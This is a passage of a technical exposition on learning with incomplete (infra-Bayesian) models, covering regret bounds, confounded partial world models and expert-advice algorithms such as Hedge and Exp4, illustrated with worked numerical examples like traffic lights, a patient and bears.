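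If outcomes also depend on the current state, the model assigns a credal set to each combination of state and action. *Crisp supra decision processes* gives the example of a tiger population that conservationists can either manage or leave alone each year. With management, the risk of extinction is 6% a year. Without it, the risk depends on how well the tigers' habitats are connected, which is hard to measure and changes over time, so the model gives only a range of 8% to 20%. The chance that the tigers survive ten years is 54% with management and between 11% and 43% without.

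### Traffic lights in numbers

Kosoy describes a town with one road from a residential area to the beach and another from there to the cinema. A third road crosses both, with traffic lights at each crossing. Every day, a controller sets how long each light stays red and green.

A driver meets a red light with a probability equal to the share of time it is red, and then waits for half its duration on average. If the light is red for r minutes and green for g, the expected wait is therefore r² / (2(r + g)). Drivers on the crossing road have a red light whenever the others have green, so their expected wait is g² / (2(r + g)). Let b, c and d be the numbers of trips to the beach, to the cinema and along the crossing road, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The total waiting cost is

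cost = ½ × [(r_B² × b + g_B² × d) / (r_B + g_B) + (r_C² × c + g_C² × d) / (r_C + g_C)]

where B and C mark the lights that beach and cinema drivers see. The reward is minus this cost.

The model requires the expected value of d to be constant. It also requires the expected value of b + c to be constant, because residents want a steady amount of leisure. The controller has to learn both constants. The model does not restrict how residents divide their trips between beach and cinema, which may depend on the weather, the films showing or the light settings.

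Suppose b + c averages 0.6 and d averages 0.5. If every light lasts 1 minute, the formula becomes

cost = 0.25 × b + 0.25 × c + 0.5 × d = 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.40

A second setting favors the beach. Beach drivers have red for 0.5 minutes and green for 1, while cinema drivers have red for 1.5 minutes and green for 1. Then

cost = 0.083 × b + 0.45 × c + 0.533 × d

| Leisure trips | All lights at 1 minute | Beach favored |
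|---|---|---|
| All to the beach | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Half to each | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| All to the cinema | 0.40 | 0.54 |

Under the first setting, b and c have the same coefficient, so it makes no difference where people go. Under the second, each trip that moves from the beach to the cinema adds about 0.37 minutes of waiting. The lower expectation of the reward is −0.40 for the first setting and −0.54 for the second, so the first is the maximin choice. The second is better only if more than about 62% of leisure trips go to the beach, and the model doesn't guarantee that.

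Neither setting is the best possible. The formula ignores queues, so halving the duration of every light would halve the cost. Kosoy calls the example extremely simplistic, but the standard approaches to repeated choices still don't fit it. One assumes that each setting has a fixed distribution of outcomes, which the changing split rules out. The other allows arbitrary changes, but needs either a limited number of settings or rewards that vary regularly with the setting. Here there are infinitely many settings, and drivers might suddenly change their habits when a red light lasts longer than some threshold. Kosoy's own algorithm has a regret bound that grows roughly with the square root of the number of days.

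### A patient and a household robot

In Kosoy's second example, a doctor chooses the doses of several drugs each month for a patient with three possible symptoms, A, B and C. Studies have shown that the probability of symptom A at doses x is f(x) + θ × g(x), where f and g are known functions and θ is a number between 0 and 1 that differs between patients. If f(x) is 0.2 and g(x) is 0.3, for example, the patient's risk of A is between 0.2 and 0.5, and the doctor can learn it over time.

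Symptom B is poorly understood and may depend on the patient's history in complicated ways, so the model puts no constraint on it. Symptom C follows formulas like the one for A, with a separate unknown number for each combination of A and B. The model therefore predicts C once B is known, much as the copying rule predicts the second bit of a pair once the first is known. If C has a probability of 0.1 without B and 0.4 with B, the overall probability of C can be anything from 0.1 to 0.4.

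In Appel and Kosoy's household robot example, people are the free part, and their behavior may depend on how the robot treated them earlier. Appel and Kosoy see a similar division for a self-driving car. Traffic is partly predictable from physical laws and common driving habits, but individual drivers have quirks, and the mix of objects within sensor range varies from place to place.

| Example | Fixed in advance | Learned | Left free |
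|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights | The waiting formula, and that two averages are constant | The two averages | The split between beach and cinema |
| Patient | How risks of A and C vary with the doses | Five numbers specific to the patient | Symptom B |
| Household robot | The list of candidate models | Which models hold for movement, objects and people | What people do within the permitted range |

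### Partial models in mainstream reinforcement learning

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns to predict the results of its actions and plans with those predictions. Predicting everything is often too hard, especially when the observations are images, so researchers also use partial models. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes models that predict only some parts of the state from models that cover only some actions.

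*Learning to Make Predictions In Partially Observable Environments Without a Generative Model* (Talvitie and Singh, 2014) illustrates the first kind with Three Card Monte. A street dealer shows a player where the ace is, turns the cards over and repeatedly swaps two of them. To win, the player only has to keep track of the ace. A model that predicts every observation would also have to predict the dealer's next swap, which could require a model of the dealer's mind. Talvitie and Singh's model takes each swap as an input and updates the position of the ace. It needs three states, one for each position, however complicated the dealer's decisions are.

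The model leaves out the crowd and the weather because they don't affect where the ace is. It uses the dealer's swaps, which do affect it, but does not predict them. In Kosoy's terms, it leaves the dealer free. Because the model can't generate the swaps, it can't simulate a whole game.

Khetarpal and colleagues studied the second kind of partial model with a simulated robot arm that moves blocks. A language model lists the actions possible in the current state, then predicts the results of only those actions. With three blocks, a search using this partial model found a reward after 2.75 simulations, and the robot finished the task in five steps. With a model that covered every action, the search found no reward in the four simulations it was allowed, and the robot did not finish within ten steps. These are averages over only four runs.

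The advantage grows quickly with the length of the plan. If there are 20 actions at each step and only one five-action sequence works, a random search needs about 3.2 million attempts on average. If the model correctly narrows the choice to four actions at each step, the search needs about 1,000. But if the model leaves out a necessary action, the search never succeeds, so Khetarpal and colleagues also analyze a version that occasionally tries excluded actions.

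Other work separates the part of the environment that actions affect from an outside process that they do not. Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, use the example of a reservoir:

tomorrow's level = today's level + inflow − water released

The operator knows this equation but has to learn how the inflow behaves. Releasing water doesn't change the weather, so the operator learns equally fast whatever it does and doesn't need to experiment. With 100 possible water levels and 10 possible releases, the main term in the regret bound is about 32 times smaller than for a standard algorithm. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) separates the problem in a similar way for a shop whose orders don't affect customer demand.

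Maran and colleagues constrain the inflow by assuming that its next value depends only on its current value, with fixed probabilities for each time of year or stage of the task. This assumption would be false if the climate changed or if someone running a dam upstream responded to the releases. Kosoy's traffic model, by contrast, allows the split between beach and cinema to respond to the lights.

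### When the omitted features influenced past actions

A model that omits a feature can mislead a planner even if it fits past data perfectly. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) shows this with an agent that visits a forest and is equally likely to meet a teddy bear or a grizzly. The reward is 1 for hugging the teddy, −0.5 for hugging the grizzly and 0 for running away. The average reward for always hugging is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25.

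Suppose the agent can see which bear it has met, and has so far hugged 90% of the teddies and 10% of the grizzlies. It then learns a partial model that predicts the reward from the actions alone, without the type of bear. Since 90% of the past hugs were with teddies, the model predicts that visiting the forest and hugging will earn

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.85

If staying at home gives a reward of 0.6, a planner that uses this model mistakenly goes to the forest, where even an agent that always hugs teddies and runs from grizzlies gets only 0.5. The model's prediction gets closer to 1 as the past behavior gets more skillful.

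Statisticians call this confounding. The type of bear influenced both the action and the reward, so the average reward after past hugs differs from the average reward that a decision to hug would bring. Talvitie and Singh avoid the problem by assuming the agent gathers its data with a "blind" policy, which chooses actions without regard to the observations. Rezende and colleagues note that in complex environments, such a policy would need an enormous amount of data to reach the interesting situations.

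A partial model can instead include a small piece of information from the agent's own decision process, such as the action it intended before any random exploration. Suppose the agent intends to hug every teddy and run from every grizzly, but sometimes takes a random action instead. The model learns that the agent intends to hug half the time, that a hug gives a reward of 1 when intended and −0.5 when the agent had intended to run, and that running gives 0. The planner can then calculate that always hugging gives an average reward of 0.25, while following the intentions gives 0.5. The model doesn't have to represent the bear, but the agent must sometimes explore, because otherwise the model would have no examples of unintended hugs.

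In experiments, planning with uncorrected models led to the wrong choice in the bear problem and to lower scores in a small version of Pac-Man. In a 3D maze with food placed at random on the left or right, the corrected model correctly predicted food at the end of about half of its simulated walks, while the uncorrected model predicted food too often.

This correction requires access to the process that chose the past actions. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) considers medical records, where a doctor may have chosen treatments partly on unrecorded signs of frailty. In a simulation of an intensive care unit, a model fitted directly to such records predicted one step ahead well, but its errors grew quickly over a nine-hour episode. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos's method uses earlier recorded observations as a substitute for the missing information.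 It reduced the errors from the second step onwards, although the resulting treatment policy scored only about 1.4% better.

The method cannot work if the hidden factor is drawn afresh at every step, because earlier observations then contain no information about it. The proof also requires an invertible matrix that relates the recorded states to all combinations of recorded state and hidden factor. The theorem does not cover the simulation, which has four recorded states and eight combinations, so its matrix is not square and has no ordinary inverse.

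An agent's habits can also make an incomplete model predict accurately. In an example from *Breaking Habits* (2025), an agent has to fetch a key before it goes to a door. On its usual route, it always has the key by the time it reaches a certain location, so a description of the state that records only the location predicts a reward there. The prediction can fail if the agent arrives by another route.

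*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) states that a predictor of outcomes can be used as a model of what actions cause only if the data include enough examples of the relevant actions and there is a valid argument that the observed relationship is causal. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) addresses the same issue in agents built from several interacting modules, where a mistaken prediction about one module can affect the predictions for others.

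### Averaging, ignoring and leaving free

A model can omit a feature in three ways, and each implies something different about the world. The traffic example shows how they differ when the model omits the split between beach and cinema.

A model can average over warm and cool days instead of distinguishing them. Suppose half of the days are warm, with 0.5 beach trips and 0.1 cinema trips, and the rest are cool, with 0.1 beach trips and 0.5 cinema trips. In the past, a controller who knew the weather used the beach-favoring lights on warm days and the 1-minute lights on cool days. The average cost in the records is 0.35 for the beach-favoring lights and 0.40 for the 1-minute lights, so favoring the beach every day looks best under a model fitted to those records. But that would cost 0.50 on cool days and about 0.43 overall. Averaging each setting's cost over all days, not just the days when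 the controller chose it, would give the right answer, provided that the pattern of trips stayed the same.

The second is to ignore the split, which amounts to claiming that it doesn't matter. This claim is correct if all lights last 1 minute, but not if they favor the beach. *Offline Action-Free Learning of Ex-BMDPs by Comparing Diverse Datasets* (2025) similarly assumes that background noise in an agent's observations is irrelevant to control, and its method deliberately does not learn the noise.

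The third is to leave the split free, which gives the range from 0.32 to 0.54. This range holds whatever the weather was when the controller made past choices, because it covers every possible split. The learned parts of the model can still be wrong. For example, if people also made more leisure trips in total on warm days, the assumption of a constant average would be false.

Aryal and colleagues' agent can average over some hypotheses and leave the choice among others unspecified. In *Crisp supra decision processes*, a model can also merge several states and leave the differences between them unspecified. The merged state gets a credal set that contains the outcome distributions of all the original states, so any guarantee for the simplified model also holds in the full environment.

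Merging the two bears in this way gives hugging a lower expectation of −0.5 and running away a lower expectation of 0. The agent therefore stays at home for a reward of 0.6, which is the right choice. It would also stay at home for a reward of 0.1, even though an agent that looked at the bear before acting could get 0.5 in the forest.

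## Choosing actions with partial hypotheses

The agent in the forest had a single model and only had to work out what to do if it was true. Usually an agent starts with a list of models and has to act to find out which of them are true.

### Two benchmarks for regret

An agent that knew a model M was true could guarantee the maximin value V per round on average, or T × V over T rounds. Regret against M is the shortfall from this total in the worst environment that M permits. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* points out that this environment may do less damage than it could for a while, if this leads the agent into a habit that loses more reward later.

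Research on adversarial environments usually uses a stricter benchmark, the best fixed action in hindsight, which is the single action that would have earned the most over the same rounds. Suppose the two options in Aryal and colleagues' test actually pay off with fixed probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4. Their agent still takes the second option, whose guaranteed average is 0.4, and earns about 400 over 1,000 rounds. Its regret against the model is zero, but its regret against the first option is about 300 and grows by 0.3 a round.

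An agent with low regret against the best fixed action in hindsight also has low regret against every true model M, because the best fixed action earns at least as much as M's maximin action, which averages at least V in any environment that M permits. When there are only a few actions, an agent can therefore aim for the stricter hindsight benchmark, and Kosoy and Pathak (2026) note in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* that Exp3, a standard algorithm for adversarial problems, is sufficient.

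An even simpler method works in the long run. The agent takes the action with the best average reward so far and tests the others less and less often. Suppose a true model guarantees a reward of 0.4 per round for one action, while an adversarial environment gives 0.9 for another action 50 times and nothing after that. The second action's average drops below 0.4 after 113 rounds, and the agent switches. By then it has received a total reward of 45, almost the 45.2 that the model guaranteed for the first action over 113 rounds.

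In longer tasks, low regret in hindsight can be unattainable. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, prove this for an agent that plays a game over many episodes against an opponent whose moves it cannot see. Their example resembles a combination lock. The opponent scrambles the intermediate positions at random in each episode, so the agent learns nothing from them, and the search is as hard as in the branching tree described earlier. With 30 moves, the agent's regret in hindsight can grow in proportion to the number of episodes for roughly the first billion episodes. But an opponent with this much control could also have withheld the reward, so the game's maximin value does not include it. Tian and colleagues give an efficient algorithm whose regret relative to the maximin value grows only as K^(2/3) over K episodes.

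In other problems, the benchmark in hindsight has no clear meaning. Kosoy observes that an environment in this framework responds only to the action the agent takes. If drivers plan their trips after seeing the day's traffic light settings, the records do not determine what the drivers would have done under different settings.

### Optimism between models, pessimism within them

The basic learning algorithm is easiest to follow when outcomes involve no chance, so that one observation can refute a model. Call a model's maximin value its promise. On each round, the agent does the following:

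1. It keeps every model that is consistent with all the outcomes so far.
2. Among these, it picks the model with the highest promise.
3. It takes the action that secures this promise.
4. If the reward falls short, it drops the model, since the model ruled out so low a reward for that action.

A true model always stays on the list, so the promised reward the agent acts on is at least as high as that of any true model. Whenever the agent receives the promised reward, it does at least as well as if it had known the true model from the start. It can incur regret only when the reward falls short of the promise, so we can bound the regret by counting these shortfalls.

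The agent is optimistic when it chooses between models and pessimistic when it evaluates each one, and it needs to be both. If it were also pessimistic between models, it would fail whenever its list included the vacuous model, which permits any outcome. That model guarantees nothing for any action and no outcome can refute it, so the agent would never have a reason to prefer one action to another. The agent must be pessimistic within models because optimism is safe only about claims that a disappointing outcome would refute. If a model specified only that an action's reward is between 0 and 1, an optimistic agent could keep expecting 1 forever, because a reward of 0 is consistent with the model.

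### Lines beneath an unknown curve

Kosoy illustrates the algorithm with an agent that can choose any number from 0 to 1 as its action. Each action has a fixed reward, also between 0 and 1. Under each incomplete model, the rewards never fall below a certain polynomial, such as a straight line, but may lie any distance above it.

Suppose the models are all the straight lines that stay between 0 and 1. A line is highest at one of its ends, so the agent only tries actions 0 and 1. At first, many lines guarantee a reward of 1, and the agent picks one that peaks at action 0. It takes that action and gets 0.3, which rules out every line above 0.3 at action 0. Some of the remaining lines still rise to 1 at action 1, so the agent tries that next and gets 0.7. No remaining line now guarantees more than 0.7, and action 1 gives exactly that, so the agent chooses it from then on.

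Suppose the true rewards follow the line 0.3 + 0.4x, except for a spike of 0.95 at action 0.5. Over 100 rounds the agent earns 0.3 + 99 × 0.7 = 69.6. The best true line guarantees 70, so the regret against it is 0.4. The best fixed action, 0.5, would have earned 95, so the regret in hindsight is 25.4. The agent never finds the spike, because no line describes it and the algorithm gives the agent no reason to try that action.

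The fully known version of the problem assumes that the rewards follow a polynomial of degree d exactly, so any d + 1 trials determine the whole curve. A straight line takes two trials, the same number as before, and in this example they also lead to action 1. But the spike makes the complete model false, because that model predicts a reward of exactly 0.5 at action 0.5. The incomplete model remains true because it predicts only that the reward there is at least 0.5.

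In the fully unknown version, the agent assumes nothing about the curve, so no algorithm can guarantee that it finds the best action. Trying one action gives no information about any other, and a spike could be in infinitely many places.

Kosoy expected the algorithm to converge quickly for polynomials of low degree but did not work out a rate. A rough bound follows from Andrei Markov's inequality, which limits the steepness of a polynomial of degree d to d² if its values stay between 0 and 1 on this range. Suppose a trial earns at least ε less than the best true model guarantees. Every curve that remains consistent with the trial must lie at or below the observed reward at that action, but any curve the agent picks later must reach at least the guaranteed reward somewhere. Because its steepness is at most d², its peak must be at least ε/d² from that action. Trials with a shortfall of at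 least ε are therefore all separated by at least ε/d². For quadratic curves and ε = 0.1, the separation is 0.025, so at most 41 such trials fit between 0 and 1.

A partial description can also keep an agent from acting badly in an environment that none of its models describes completely. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* uses a sequence with a 1 at every position whose number is square-free (not divisible by any square larger than 1) and a 0 everywhere else. Suppose each 1 gives the agent a loss of 1, and the agent takes a harmful action, which adds a further loss of 1, for as long as its observations follow this pattern. If its models are all complete and describe random processes with finitely many states, long stretches of the pattern are extremely unlikely under every one of them. The harmful action then adds almost nothing to the agent's regret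 under these models, so a learning algorithm can have low regret and still behave this way.

We can add the incomplete model "every fourth bit and every ninth bit is 0", which leaves about 67% of positions free. An agent that avoids the harmful action then loses at most 0.67 a round on average. The square-free sequence satisfies the model and has ones at about 61% of positions. An agent with the habit would lose 1.61 a round on it, so its regret against the model would grow by about 0.94 every round. An algorithm with low regret against this model therefore cannot have the habit, even though the model isn't defined in terms of square-free numbers.

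### Why equations are easier to learn than inequalities

The number of broken promises depends on how much the agent learns from each one. Kosoy compared two simple cases, again without chance.

In one of them, each hypothesis is a list of D unknown numbers, and every action and outcome together give a linear equation that these numbers must satisfy. Imagine a machine with a dial that the agent sets to any position a from 0 to 1. The machine pays out gold and silver with a total weight of

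h₁ × (1 − a) + h₂ × a

where h₁ and h₂ are unknown numbers between 0 and 1. How the weight divides between the metals is left open. A unit of gold is worth 1 and a unit of silver is worth 0.5, so in the worst case everything is silver and the payout is worth half the total weight.

The most optimistic hypothesis sets both numbers to 1 and guarantees a value of 0.5. The agent turns the dial to 0 and gets 0.1 of gold and 0.2 of silver, worth 0.2. This is less than the guaranteed 0.5, but the total weight of 0.3 shows that h₁ is exactly 0.3. The agent then turns the dial to 1, where 0.5 is still possible, and gets 0.8 of silver, worth 0.4, so h₂ must be 0.8. The remaining hypothesis guarantees 0.4 with the dial at 1, and this guarantee never fails.

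The same argument works in general. When a promise fails, the outcome gives an equation that the true hypothesis satisfies and the hypothesis just tried does not. This equation doesn't follow from the earlier ones, so it reduces the dimension of the surviving set by at least 1, for example from a plane to a line or from a line to a point. With D unknown numbers, there can be at most D mistakes, however many actions there are.

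Kosoy's other case uses inequalities. Actions and hypotheses are both unit vectors. Under hypothesis h, action a earns at least h · a, the cosine of the angle between them. The highest reward that h guarantees is therefore always 1, for the action that points the same way as h. The agent observes only the reward.

Suppose the environment gives a reward of 0.98 for every action whose guaranteed reward is 0.98 or less, even one that points directly away from h, where the guarantee is −1. This reward refutes only the hypotheses that guarantee more than 0.98 for the action just tried, which all lie within 11.5 degrees of that action. With two coordinates, the directions form a circle, and the agent may need 16 trials to rule out every false hypothesis. With three, they form a sphere, each trial rules out the hypotheses in 1% of it, and the agent may need at least 100 trials. With eleven, it may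 need at least about 82 million. If the reward were exactly h · a, the agent would make at most eleven mistakes with eleven coordinates.

The inequalities are hard to learn because the environment can give more reward than they guarantee. When it does, the agent can detect the true guarantee only by trying an action very close to the right direction. The straight lines were also inequalities, but there the actions lay along a single dimension, so the agent could make only a few trials that lost much reward.

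The best possible guarantees vary even more widely in a related prediction problem. In *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025), a learner can predict several labels at once. The prediction counts as correct if one of the labels is right and the true hypothesis permits all of them. Depending on the hypothesis class, the best guaranteed limit on mistakes over N rounds is constant, √N, or N, up to logarithmic factors.

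### Infinitely many actions and random outcomes

When outcomes are random, a single observation rarely refutes a model, so the agent has to judge by averages. Kosoy's algorithm for imprecise bandits picks the surviving hypothesis with the highest promise and repeats its recommended action until the average outcome is precise enough to narrow the set of hypotheses substantially in some direction. Then it picks again. If the average fits the chosen hypothesis, the rewards have been close to the promise. If it doesn't, the set shrinks, which can happen only a limited number of times before the remaining differences are too small to matter.

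For the reason just described, the method requires models that constrain the average outcome with linear equations. Kosoy reports that early attempts with simple inequalities on the expected reward often led to poor bounds. It is therefore important for the agent to observe more than its reward. If the reward is a single number and a model can constrain only its average, an equation either fixes that average or leaves it unconstrained. The agent can get around this by also recording the square of each reward. For rewards between −1 and 1, a model could then specify that the squares average 0.25. The average reward may then be anything from −0.5 to 0.5, so the lower expectation is −0.5.

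Kosoy's bound for T rounds has the form

regret ≤ (R / S) × D² × W^(5/6) × √T + D² × C

leaving out constants and logarithms. Here D is the number of coordinates that describe a hypothesis, W is the number of equations, and C is the range of possible rewards. The number of actions does not appear and may be infinite, because the agent only takes actions that some hypothesis recommends. The bound covers the traffic lights as well as the patient with three symptoms.

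R and S have no counterpart in the usual theory. R is a kind of condition number that reflects how strongly errors in the measured outcomes can affect the estimated hypothesis. S measures how sharply a model's equations cut through the set of possible outcomes. Suppose the possible average outcomes fill a disc of radius 1, the reward is the horizontal coordinate, and a model fixes the vertical coordinate at 0.99. The permitted outcomes form a short line near the top of the disc, and the lowest reward on it is −0.141. If the true vertical coordinate is 0.98, the lowest reward is −0.199, so an error of 0.01 in the vertical coordinate changes the lowest reward by 0.058. Near a vertical coordinate of 0.6, the same error changes it by only 0.007. Kosoy's thesis shows that any bound of this kind must depend on both R and S.

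The factors multiplying the square root in the regret bound can be large. For the patient, Kosoy calculates S = 1, R of at most 12, D = 10 and W = 5. If monthly rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound's main term doesn't fall below the trivial bound of T until about 21 million months. Appel and Kosoy later reduced D² to D and made some smaller changes, which lowers the figure to about 290,000 months. These figures come from worst-case bounds with the constants left out, so they are a poor guide to how fast a doctor would learn in practice.

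### Joining the forecast to the choice

In Appel and Kosoy's algorithm, the market estimator described earlier forecasts the outcome of every available action, and a second procedure uses the forecasts to choose an action. This procedure extends Estimations to Decisions, an algorithm that Dylan Foster and colleagues developed for complete models.

For each model, the agent keeps a running total of the squared distance between the model and the forecasts for the actions it has chosen. A true model's total is very unlikely to exceed a known limit, so the agent discards any model whose total does. It then looks for a probability distribution over actions that does well against the remaining models. This distribution may earn less than the reward a model guarantees if it also tests that model. It should not earn much less when the model's predictions for the chosen actions are almost the same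 as the forecast, because the agent would then lose reward and learn almost nothing.

Suppose rewards are 0 or 1, and the forecast gives action A an average of 0.6 and action B an average of 0.5. Under one surviving model, B earns an average of at least 0.9, and A's average is unrestricted. If the agent only ever took A, no observation could count against this model, and the agent could be missing 0.3 a round forever. Each time the agent takes B, it gives up 0.1 according to the forecast but adds about 0.106 to the model's total distance. With 100 models and a 1% allowance for error, the limit on that distance is about 9.9. If the forecast for B stays at 0.5, the agent discards the model after about 94 trials of B, giving up about 9.4 in reward. If the model is true, its bettor in the market gains wealth, the forecast for B rises, and the agent takes B because its forecast is higher than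 A's.

Appel and Kosoy measure the difficulty of a problem with a "decision-estimation coefficient". Roughly, this is the shortfall per round that the agent cannot avoid against models within a distance ε of its forecast. Their regret bound is

regret ≤ 2T × coefficient(ε) + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β / T)

where β is the limit on a true model's total distance, α is the limit on how much the forecasts overestimate the reward, and δ is the allowance for error. The pessimist in the market is there to keep α small.

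If the coefficient shrinks in proportion to ε, the first term grows as √T. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than any power of ε, no algorithm can keep its regret below T^c for any fixed c < 1. The coefficient therefore largely determines which problems an agent can learn at a reasonable rate, although there is a gap between the upper and lower bounds.

The framework also covers tasks with several steps. Appel and Kosoy treat each episode as one round, a complete policy for the episode as the action, and everything that happens during it as the outcome. For episodes with H steps, S states and A actions per state, they obtain

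regret ≤ H × √(S³ × A × T)

over T episodes, again without constants and logarithms. The proof replaces each model with a less specific one that recommends a single action in each state at each step and leaves the results of all other actions free. The replacement is true whenever the original is, and low regret against it implies low regret against the original.

Tian and colleagues' bound for the same kind of problem grows as T^(2/3), so Appel and Kosoy's is better in the long run. But the new bound depends more heavily on the number of states. With rewards on the same scale, it is smaller only when T exceeds about S⁷ × A, or about 40 million episodes for 10 states and 4 actions. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is also inefficient to run, unlike Tian and colleagues'.

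### The cost of computing a choice

Kosoy and Pathak give an efficient algorithm with √T regret for the special case where the actions and the possible outcomes each fill a ball, and the reward and the model's equations are linear. Their agent starts by treating very few average outcomes as possible and adds more as it observes more. It chooses the action with the best worst case among the outcomes it has included so far. This is again optimism, because an agent that has overlooked some bad outcomes overrates its actions. The agent never has to learn about outcomes that the environment could produce but never does.

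An early version of the algorithm repeats each action for a fixed number of rounds before checking the average, and its regret grows as T^(2/3). The improved version checks after every round and stops repeating the action as soon as the average strays too far from what the agent expected. Over a million rounds, this reduces the growth term from 10,000 to 1,000. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found this improvement while working from the authors' notes.

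Small changes to the assumptions make the problem NP-hard. For example, the ball of outcomes can be replaced with a simplex, the shape formed by all probability distributions over a finite list, or the actions can fill a general shape with flat sides. In both cases, even an agent that knew the true model could not efficiently find its maximin action unless P = NP. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which finding the maximin action is easy but learning is still hard. It is not known whether an efficient algorithm can achieve √T regret in tasks with several steps.

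## Prediction with expert advice

Prediction with expert advice is an agnostic setting, which does not assume that any hypothesis is true, even an incomplete one. The learner has N experts, which may be people, programs or fixed rules, and tries to keep its total loss not much higher than the best expert's on whatever sequence occurs. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) explains that without such an assumption, a useful bound is possible only on regret, the difference between these two losses, and not on the learner's total loss.

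### Exponential weights

Suppose each expert's loss on each round is a number from 0 to 1. The standard algorithm is called exponential weights, or Hedge:

1. Before the first round, give every expert a weight of 1/N.
2. On each round, pick an expert at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and follow its advice.
3. After the round, record the loss of every expert, including those not followed.
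4. Multiply each expert's weight by exp(−η × its loss).
5. Rescale the weights to add up to 1, and go back to step 2.

*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) traces the method to work by Vovk in 1990 and by Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth in 1994. The number η is the learning rate. *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) gives the bound for η = √(8 ln N / T), which holds on every sequence of T rounds:

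expected regret against the best expert ≤ √(T × ln N / 2)

With 10 experts and 1,000 rounds, η is about 0.136 and the bound is about 34. If the best expert loses 200, the learner can expect to lose at most 234. With 1,000 experts, the bound rises only to 59.

The proof follows a single quantity W, the average over all experts of exp(−η × total loss so far), which starts at 1. At the end, W is at least 1/N times the best expert's term:

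W ≥ (1/N) × exp(−η × best expert's total loss)

Each round multiplies W by the weighted average of exp(−η × loss). By Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random quantities, this factor is at most exp(−η × learner's expected loss + η²/8). Taking logarithms and combining the two limits on W gives

expected regret ≤ ln N / η + η × T / 8

*Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts* (2012) uses the same steps in a more general setting. If η is small, the first term is large and the learner is slow to abandon bad experts, while if η is large, the second term is large and the learner overreacts to single rounds. The best η makes the two terms equal, at about 17 each in the example.

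The learner needs to know T to set this rate. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) gives a version whose learning rate shrinks over time, with a bound of √(T ln N) for every T, or about 48 in the example. No algorithm's worst-case regret can grow more slowly than this. A fair coin shows why regret has to grow with √T. Suppose one expert always predicts heads and the other always tails. Any learner expects 500 mistakes in 1,000 tosses, but the luckier expert makes only about 487 on average.

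### Constant regret under logarithmic loss

The bound is much better if the experts give probabilities and the loss is −ln of the probability given to the actual outcome. The learner sets η to 1 and forecasts the weighted average of the experts' probabilities. Step 4 then multiplies each expert's weight by exp(ln p) = p, where p is the probability that expert gave to the outcome. This is Bayes's rule, so the learner is a Bayesian with equal prior weights on the experts, as *Scale-free Unconstrained Online Learning for Curved Losses* (2022) notes.

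The proof no longer needs Hoeffding's lemma. The learner's loss on each round is exactly the fall in ln W, so its total loss is −ln W, and

learner's total loss ≤ best expert's total loss + ln N

For 10 experts, the regret is at most 2.3, however long the sequence is. With unequal prior weights, ln N becomes ln(1 / the expert's prior weight), which gives the k ln 2 in the bounds for Solomonoff induction. *Generalised Mixability, Constant Regret, and Bayesian Updating* (2014) describes a property of loss functions, called mixability, that determines when a constant bound is possible. Logarithmic loss is mixable, but a loss that counts mistakes is not, as the coin example shows.

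### When every expert is wrong

If one expert gives the true probabilities, low regret implies accurate forecasts. When the truth is p, the expected extra loss from forecasting q is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to q, which is zero only if q equals p. If one of 10 experts is correct, the expected sum of these extra losses over all time is at most 2.3.

If no expert is correct, the learner's loss is still close to the best expert's, but its forecasts need not approach the true probabilities. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. One expert always gives heads a probability of 0.9, and the other always gives it 0.2. Their expected losses per toss are 0.98 and 1.05, so the learner's forecast eventually settles at 0.9. A constant forecast of 0.6 would lose only 0.67 per toss. The regret bound still holds because it compares the learner only with the two experts, and neither forecasts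 0.6.

The copied bits show how this can lead to more mistakes. Suppose that 80% of the free bits in 500 pairs are ones. One expert always predicts 1 and so makes 200 mistakes. The other uses the copying rule to predict every copy correctly but predicts 0 for every free bit, so it makes 400 mistakes. Hedge shifts its weight to the first expert, and its expected number of mistakes is at most about 219. But the first expert gets 100 of the copies wrong, and so will a learner that follows it. Using the copying rule for the copies and predicting 1 for the free bits would have led to only 100 mistakes, half as many as the first expert makes.

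The learner could add experts that combine the rule with other predictions, for example by giving every expert a twin that makes the same forecasts for the free bits but always predicts a copy correctly. No expert can then do better than its twin. But if there are 20 such rules, each about different bits, every original expert needs about a million versions to cover all the combinations. The bound for logarithmic loss rises by only 20 ln 2, or about 14, but the learner has to run all the versions. It doesn't need these extra versions if experts can abstain outside their own subject.

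### Experts that recommend actions

Hedge needs to know how every expert would have done, which is usually possible in forecasting. An agent that acts normally sees only the result of its own action. Eldowa, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *Information Capacity Regret Bounds for Bandits with Mediator Feedback*, study Exp4, an algorithm that Peter Auer and colleagues designed for this case. It divides the observed loss by the probability with which it took the action and treats the losses of all other actions as zero. These estimates are correct on average. With K actions, its regret is at most about

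√(K × T × ln N)

Trying an action gives information about every expert that recommended it, so the regret bound depends on the number of experts only through its logarithm. With four actions, 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 530, ignoring constant factors.

In a task with many steps, the experts can be complete policies and each round a whole episode. There are too many possible episodes for K to be a useful measure, so Eldowa and colleagues replace it with a quantity that shrinks as the policies become more alike, because similar policies often produce the same episodes. This works even when an adversary changes the rewards, if each policy always has the same distribution over episodes.

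### Advice in reactive environments

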